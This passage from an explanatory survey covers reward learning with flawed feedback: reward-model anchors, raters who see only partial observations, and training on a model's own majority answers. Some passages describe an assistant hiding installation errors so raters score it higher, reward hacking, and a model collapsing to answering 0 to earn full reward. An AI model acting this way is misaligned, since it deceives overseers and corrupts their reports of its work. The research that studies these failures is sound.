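Anchors helped a lot on RewardBench and little or not at all on PPE-P. The researchers also trained a policy on the MultiPref reward models and measured its quality with another, larger reward model. The reward models with anchors kept working well, while the version without anchors soon led to reward hacking.

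The proof probably doesn't explain these gains. Doubling all means and spreads, or shifting all means equally, doesn't change which response ranks higher, so removing this ambiguity with anchors doesn't help choose the better response. But the anchors also give the model a strong judge's opinion of each response, which the baselines in the table never received. A baseline trained on the same opinions would show how much the two-threshold model contributes.

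Anchors don't remove a shared bias either. If the judge also adds 0.2 per 100 words, long responses reach both thresholds more often, and the equations return a mean that includes the length bias. Anchors set the scale of the reward, but the judge still has to be right about what counts as good.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can have the right values and still give misleading feedback because they don't know what happened. In an early robot experiment, people watching a video rewarded a simulated hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such raters. In this model, a rater sees an observation, assigns a probability to each sequence of events that might have produced it, and judges by the average reward under these beliefs.

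Their main example is an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. If an installation fails, the assistant can hide the error messages, and the rater then can't tell whether it skipped the installation or tried and failed. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden one −6 and a skipped installation 0. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log means a hidden failure, the average value of a silent log is −0.6. Standard training uses this as the reward for hiding the error, so hiding it looks much better than showing it.

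Lang and colleagues prove that, when each state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best to raters but isn't truly optimal has at least one of two faults. It leads raters to overestimate it more than they would the best policy, or it sacrifices true reward so that raters underestimate it less than they would the best policy. An assistant with the second fault might fill the log with details the rater would rather not read, to prove that it did the work.

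If the developers know the rater's beliefs, they can use them to correct the feedback in place of an estimate of the inverse corruption function. Let h be the reward for a hidden failure and k the reward for skipping. The silent log gives the equation 0.1h + 0.9k = −0.6. Suppose the rater assigns a 60% probability to a hidden failure for a second kind of log and values that log at −3.6. This gives 0.6h + 0.4k = −3.6, and the only solution to the two equations is h = −6 and k = 0.

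The beliefs have to differ enough between observations. If the second probability were 12% instead of 60%, an error of 0.01 in one of the two values could shift the estimate of h by about 0.45, compared with less than 0.02 at 60%. This is the same problem as dividing by a small J. Lang and colleagues prove that, if the beliefs determine the reward, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result, but the size of those resulting errors depends on the same kind of inverse.

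Feedback does not show some differences in reward. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so comparisons provide information only about an average of the two rewards. A reward function that gives a very large bonus for success with suppressed errors can fit the comparisons as well as the true one, and a policy trained on it would hide errors.

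Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four small problems with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard training found the best policy in none of them, while training with the correction found it in three. In the fourth, the assistant continued to hide errors because of the ambiguity just described. One of the three successful cases also had an ambiguity, and they attributed that success to luck.

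*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a rater's beliefs by features, such as how firmly a hand grasped a ball, because real raters don't hold probabilities for every possible sequence of events. A rater's score is the sum of the features they believe are present, each weighted by how much they value it. The true return uses the same weights but the features that are actually present.

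Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity in the true return. In that case, a fixed linear map turns the rater's scores into true returns. A belief model is complete whenever the features of every possible outcome are a weighted combination of the features that the rater believes they see in some set of observations. An inexact belief model can still recover the true returns if it is complete and can represent every combination of scores and true returns that the correct model allows.

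The length bias could also come from a false belief. Raters who value only thoroughness, but believe that every extra 100 words makes a response more thorough, would make the same choices as raters who like long responses. A developer who knows that the raters hold this belief, and can measure how thorough a response is, can correct for it. But the developer can't tell from the choices alone whether the raters hold this belief, so the model of their beliefs has to come from another source.

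Lang and Forré suggest building it from the internal features of a large pretrained model, which may contain the concepts that people use, but they have not tested this. The proposal requires the model to represent what a response contains separately from what a rater would think it contains.

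## Training on a model's own majority answer

When developers have questions but no answer key, rater or reward model, the model being trained can supply its own labels. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) introduced *test-time reinforcement learning*, which trains a model on the same questions it will later be tested on. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most frequent final answer becomes the label. A response gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the 64 responses. Because the model's answers determine the reward, the corruption function changes with every update.

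With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500 it rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, close to the result of training on the true answers. After training, a single response from the model was, on average, more likely to be right than the majority answer among 64 responses had been before training.

Part of this gain may come from memorised answers, a possibility also raised in the dispute over random rewards, and Gupta and Joshi extend that warning to AIME 2024. Models from other families mostly gained less. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME 2024 and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500, while Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME 2024.

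Some of the gain may not come from better mathematical ability. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and training cut this to 624 while raising accuracy on them to 71.2%. A model that does worse on easy problems than on harder ones is probably held back by something other than mathematical ability, such as failing to stop once it has the answer.

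### How wrong labels can give right rewards

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The table shows how this can happen with 16 responses to one question.

| Final answer | Responses | Reward from the vote | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer, wrong | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other wrong answers, all different | 12 | 0 | 0 |

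The label is wrong, but the 12 other wrong answers don't match it and correctly get a reward of zero, so 12 of the 16 rewards are right. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". It was common because the untrained model's answers varied so much that the most frequent one made up only 16.6% of responses. A right label makes every reward right, so the two percentages imply that about 87% of rewards were right on the questions with a wrong label.

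However, 92% is not far above the roughly 87% that a verifier would get by rejecting every answer, since the untrained model answered about 13% of the questions correctly. Such a verifier would teach the model nothing. In the table, it would get 15 of 16 rewards right, while the vote gets only 12 right. The vote's false-positive rate is 3/15 and its false-negative rate is 1, so J is −0.2. Because of its four mistakes, training on this question alone makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely.

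### Why wrong labels can cancel out

Training can help even when most labels are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at whole batches. Each update adds up the changes from many questions, and a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it.

If the errors from wrong labels point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only with the square root of the number of questions. The updates that true labels would produce share a direction, so their sum eventually grows in proportion to the number of questions. With 16 times as many questions, the useful part of the update becomes up to 16 times as large, while the error becomes only four times as large.

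For each of five models, Wilson and colleagues estimated the cosine between the average update from majority labels and the average update from true labels. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction. The estimate was 1 within the margin of error for every model.

They also reversed some of the true rewards for one model's responses. Reversing about 20% at random left the cosine at about 1, but reversing the same share by a rule that targeted the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses lowered it to 0.29. Reversing about 31% by this rule lowered it to −0.13, so the update pointed away from the right direction. Wrong labels therefore do much more harm when their errors follow a pattern.

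Despite the match in direction, training on votes improved accuracy less than training on true labels. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was right on 74.7% of MATH-500 problems at the start. After 20 steps, it was right on 77.2% when the model trained on votes and 84.5% when it trained on true labels. Errors at different steps were slightly aligned, so they accumulated faster than unrelated errors would have. These runs were too short to show what happens after hundreds of steps.

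### Why the method collapses

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics questions. At first, majority labels worked as well as true ones, but then accuracy fell while the training reward kept rising. In one run, Gupta and Joshi report, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Even with the most stable settings He and colleagues found, the model collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

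Training a model on its own majority answer makes that answer more common. In an idealised version, training fully on one label multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is again the drift penalty. A real update raises the odds by less. Suppose each round doubles them, and that a wrong answer starts with 40% of responses and the correct one with 30%.

| Round | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer |
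|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 57% | 21% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 84% | 8% |

He et al. prove that if the same answer stays in the majority and its share grows in every round, that share approaches 100%, whether or not the answer is right. They also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a related reward based on the model's confidence. Only three answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On the other 22, training made the model more certain of the answer it already gave.

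This process also removes the variation in answers that made early rewards accurate. Once all 16 responses give the same wrong answer, all 16 rewards are wrong. They are also equal, so the question no longer contributes to the update. The model can then correct the mistake only through what it learns from other questions.

Training on some questions sometimes helps a model answer others. When He and colleagues trained a model on problems where the rewarded answer was mostly wrong, it began to solve two problems it hadn't trained on. Wilson and colleagues found that, of 66 difficult test problems with a wrong majority answer, 13 had a right one after 20 steps. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes, so it doesn't cover these cases.

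But a model can also come to make the same mistake on many questions. Rahman and colleagues show two responses from a Qwen2.5-3B model after 846 steps of training on science questions. One problem asked how to prepare a sugar solution, and the other asked for the top speed of a wheel. The model reached the correct results, 68.4 grams and a formula, in its reasoning, but gave 0 as the final answer to both. Because all its responses agreed, they earned the full reward. Answering 0 to everything is an extreme case of an error shared across questions, which larger batches can't cancel.

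### What the model's agreement cannot reveal

Suppose a model answers 73 in 90% of its responses and 37 in the rest. The votes, rewards and updates are the same whichever answer is correct, much as in the mirror worlds of the corrupt reward problem. Training on this question makes the model's responses agree more often and raises its confidence, even if 73 is wrong. A developer could easily notice a model that answers 0 to every question, but would not easily notice a plausible mistake on one question.

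*From the Inside Out* (2026) compared majority-vote labels with true labels for training Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024. The share of responses that gave the majority answer rose much faster with majority-vote labels, but accuracy didn't improve to match, a mismatch that could be detected only with the true answers.

He et al. suggest using the number of steps before collapse to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. They say this measure needs no true labels, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards are correct, and checking that requires true labels.

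Training on majority answers can make a model lose problems it used to solve without lowering its average accuracy. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of three models in which 21.6% of problems were lost and only 0.7% newly learned, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. This can happen when a model becomes more reliable on problems it usually solves but loses those it solves only occasionally.

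He et al. found no collapse within 600 steps when training on 32 or 128 questions, but consistent collapse with 512 or more. They think the model memorises answers to a small set without changing its general behaviour much. This may be why the original method worked on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Labels can still be wrong when training doesn't collapse. In one test with 32 questions chosen because the model's majority answer was wrong, every label was wrong after 100 steps, though the model still improved on other problems.

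Some methods try to stabilise training without outside information. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one that intervenes when correct answers seem to be disappearing from the votes. Gupta and Joshi conclude that such methods delay collapse but can't correct a consistently wrong majority.

### Checking the answer before rewarding it

In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) check only the majority answer, using Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. If their system can prove the answer correct, the responses that gave it earn a reward. Each group of eight responses needs one check.

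If the proof attempt fails, the majority answer earns no positive reward, and each other answer is rewarded according to how common it is among the non-majority responses. Suppose four responses give the majority answer, three give a second answer and one gives a third. With the paper's settings, the majority answer gets about 0, the second answer 0.09 and the third −0.25. The fallback therefore rewards the second most common answer without checking whether it is correct.

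Across nine benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 35.40% when trained with this method, 35.56% with true labels and 32.64% with plain voting. The method also roughly matched true labels on two other models. Only 84.5% of the answers its checks accepted were right, mostly because of errors in translating questions into formal language.

Another version, which rewarded the majority even when the proof failed, scored 28.26%, 4.4 points below plain voting. Under the researchers' definitions, this version gives exactly the same rewards as plain voting, so the gap must come from something else, such as differences between runs. It therefore doesn't support their conclusion that rewarding unproved majorities speeds up collapse. The method's 2.8-point gain over plain voting is also uncertain for this reason, although the method beat plain voting on all three models.

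The experiment suggests that developers don't need to check every response, since one check can prevent a popular mistake from earning a reward. But the method attempts a proof for every question each time it comes up, and it works only for questions that the system can translate into formal statements.

### Buying labels for the right questions

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, instead obtain true answers to 20% of the questions in each batch. Their method, CARE, sorts questions in three steps:

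1. A small classifier estimates how likely each majority label is to be right. CARE keeps the most reliable labels but gives them less weight the more doubtful they are.
2. Among the remaining questions, a second classifier estimates how much a true label would change the advantages of the model's responses. CARE obtains labels for the questions where this change is largest.
3. CARE leaves the rest out of training.

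The classifiers learn from the labels obtained so far, using features such as the spread of answers, the length of responses and the model's internal activations. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.89% | 14.72% | 25.39% |
| Majority vote | 23.18% | 32.03% | 36.52% |
| Vote, plus true labels for a random 20% | 22.86% | 32.15% | 35.46% |
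| CARE, true labels for 20% | 25.67% | 37.07% | 43.59% |
| True labels for all questions | 26.69% | 41.14% | 44.59% |

Using true labels for a random fifth of the questions made almost no difference, because most of the wrong majority labels remained. Training on that fifth alone worked better than also training on the other questions with their majority labels. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, CARE matched training with true labels for every question when it had true labels for 40% of them.

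The comparison with labelling randomly chosen questions exaggerates the value of choosing questions well, since only CARE also drops doubtful ones. In another test, the researchers used the true answers to find the questions where a label would matter most, but kept majority labels for the rest. The 8-billion-parameter model then scored 39.51%, better than with randomly chosen questions but worse than with CARE. Developers with few labels should therefore use them where the majority is probably wrong, and leave out doubtful questions they can't label.

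Labeling a fifth of 17,000 questions still takes 3,400 labels per pass, more than twice the number of answers El Mansouri and colleagues set aside for calibration.

### Using weak evidence as extra votes

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses a much less reliable check. A language model turns each response into a short Python program, runs it and compares the result with the response's answer. If they match, the response counts as several votes instead of one.

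Only 25% to 39% of the responses that passed this check were right. Yet the method beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it raised the AIME 2024 score from 15.8% to 20.8%.

A check can help even if most of the responses it passes are wrong, as long as it passes right responses at a higher rate than wrong ones (J > 0). For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the reported rates imply that about 13% of all responses were right, compared with 25% of those that passed. The check passed about 52% of right responses and 24% of wrong ones, so J was about 0.28.

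Suppose a wrong answer has six votes and the correct one has three. If one of the six and two of the three pass the check, and each response that passes counts as five votes, the correct answer wins 11 to 10. Counting only the responses that passed was less reliable because it discards about half of the correct ones. With weighted votes, the check can change the result in close cases without overturning a large majority on weak evidence. On AIME 2024, the weighting changed the label for only 5.4% of the questions.

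The source of the evidence seems to matter more than the strength of the model that writes the program. Three models each wrote programs to check their own responses, and all did better than with plain voting. On logic puzzles, where a solver could check the reasoning, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5%, while plain voting lowered it to 48.6%. But when Liao and colleagues used a model with very weak coding skills to write the programs, its errors made the labels less stable than those from plain voting.
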